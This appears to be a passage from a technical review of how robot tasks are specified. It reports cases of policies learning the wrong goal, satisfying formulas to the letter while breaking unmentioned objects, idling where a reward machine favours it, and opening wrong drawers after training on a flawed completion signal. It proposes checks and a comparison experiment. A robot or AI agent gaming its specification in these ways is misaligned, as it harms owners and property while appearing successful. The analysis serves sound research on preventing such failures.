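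π0.5 had not lost the ability to find the object. The parts of the network that process the object's name focused on its new position even as the arm moved to the old one. In a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route by which the instruction affects the arm through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route from instruction to action raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, with 199 successful reaches out of 200, so ordinary tests could not have exposed the conflict.

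Zhang and colleagues strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct route, without retraining. Success on tasks with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Formulas and reward machines don't prevent this kind of failure when a trained policy carries them out. If *rinsed* was true only at one sink during training, a policy may learn to go to that sink. Logic-VLA receives the formula directly and still violates it in about a fifth of its flights. A planner that scores its plans with the formula has less opportunity to learn a different goal, but the network that labels states as *rinsed* may still have learned to recognise the sink instead of the rinsing.

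### Satisfying a statement to the letter

Even an agent with perfect perception and a perfect planner can satisfy a formula in a way that the formula's author would object to. The kitchen formula doesn't mention plates, so a robot that takes the quickest route to the shelf and knocks a stack of them onto the floor satisfies it just as well as one that goes around.

A reward machine can even make it more rewarding to break the plates. If each step of delay multiplies the final reward by 0.9, a route that is two steps shorter earns about 23% more. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this in their example of an agent that fetches coffee in an office with fragile decorations. Their machine gives a reward only if the agent reaches the office and is not on a decoration, and it ends the task without a reward if the agent breaks one earlier. This works because the designers thought to include a proposition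 for the decorations. Without it, the machine would give the same reward for delivering the coffee even if the agent broke decorations on the way.

In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, the simulator's completion signal was correct about the middle drawer but did not account for the others. After training on this signal, the share of attempts in which the robot pulled open the wrong drawer rose by about 5 percentage points, including attempts in which it also completed the task. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10 points.

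A robot can also satisfy a statement without doing anything useful. A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies G ¬wet. The rule "whenever there is a spill, wipe it up eventually", or G(spill → F wiped), holds for a robot that never carries liquids. The kitchen formula rules out idleness because it requires the cup to reach the shelf, but the kitchen reward machine may still favor it. Suppose the only route has a 60% chance of slipping into the puddle, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for the puddle. Ignoring delay, trying earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and standing still earns 0, so the best policy is to leave the cup where it is.

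Several simple checks can catch such cases before the robot moves:

- Run the formula or machine on a trace in which the robot does nothing. If the trace passes, or earns as much as a real attempt, the statement lacks a requirement. The same check exposed the weak cube benchmark for goal images, where an idle robot passed about half the time.
- Replace one part of the formula with "false" and test the same trace again. Engineers who verify computer chips call this *vacuity detection*. For the spill rule, replacing "F wiped" leaves G(spill → false), which just means that no spill ever happens. If the trace still passes, the wiping played no part in the success.
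- Look for loops in a reward machine that earn a net reward, like the one in Creus Castanver and colleagues' robot-arm machine.
- Compare the predicted final scene with the scene that would result if the robot did nothing, and show the owner every difference that the task statement doesn't mention.

A person still has to judge the results. A trace without spills satisfies the spill rule vacuously, but it may be what the owner wanted. Comparing the scenes would reveal the broken plates only if the world model predicted them.

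### The same agent with different formats

Differences between agents make it hard to say how much any of these failures depends on the format. A fairer comparison gives one agent the same task in two formats. Three experiments from earlier sections come close to this, but each result has another possible explanation. Strohm and colleagues' robot did better with goal images than with sentences, though the network that converted sentences into goal embeddings may have been weak. Hu and colleagues' real arm did better with instructions than with images, perhaps because the system turned each instruction into a goal it could reach. Torshizi and colleagues' robot did better with temporal logic formulas than with cost functions, but a VLM wrote both and may be better at writing formulas.

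The two comparisons of words and pictures had opposite results, which suggests that how a task is converted into a cost function matters at least as much as its format. None of the three comparisons includes a reward machine.

A test comparing the four formats could use one world model and one planner, and change only the cost function. Several people would watch a kitchen chore and then describe it as a series of goal images, a sentence, a formula and a reward machine, in random order and with equal time for each. A simulator would record what happened, and that record, rather than each format's own measure of success, would determine whether the agent had completed the chore.

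Four variations would then separate the failures. Changing the task but not the scene would show whether the agent ignores the statement. Sampling more plans would show whether it exploits its judge. Moving the cup away from its usual place in the training data would show whether the goal is tied to that place, and putting a stack of plates on the shortest route would show how the agent treats things nobody mentioned. Repeating every trial with perfect predictions and perfect labels would show how much of each failure comes from the world model or from perception. Each format would need about 200 trials in each variation to reliably distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 90%.
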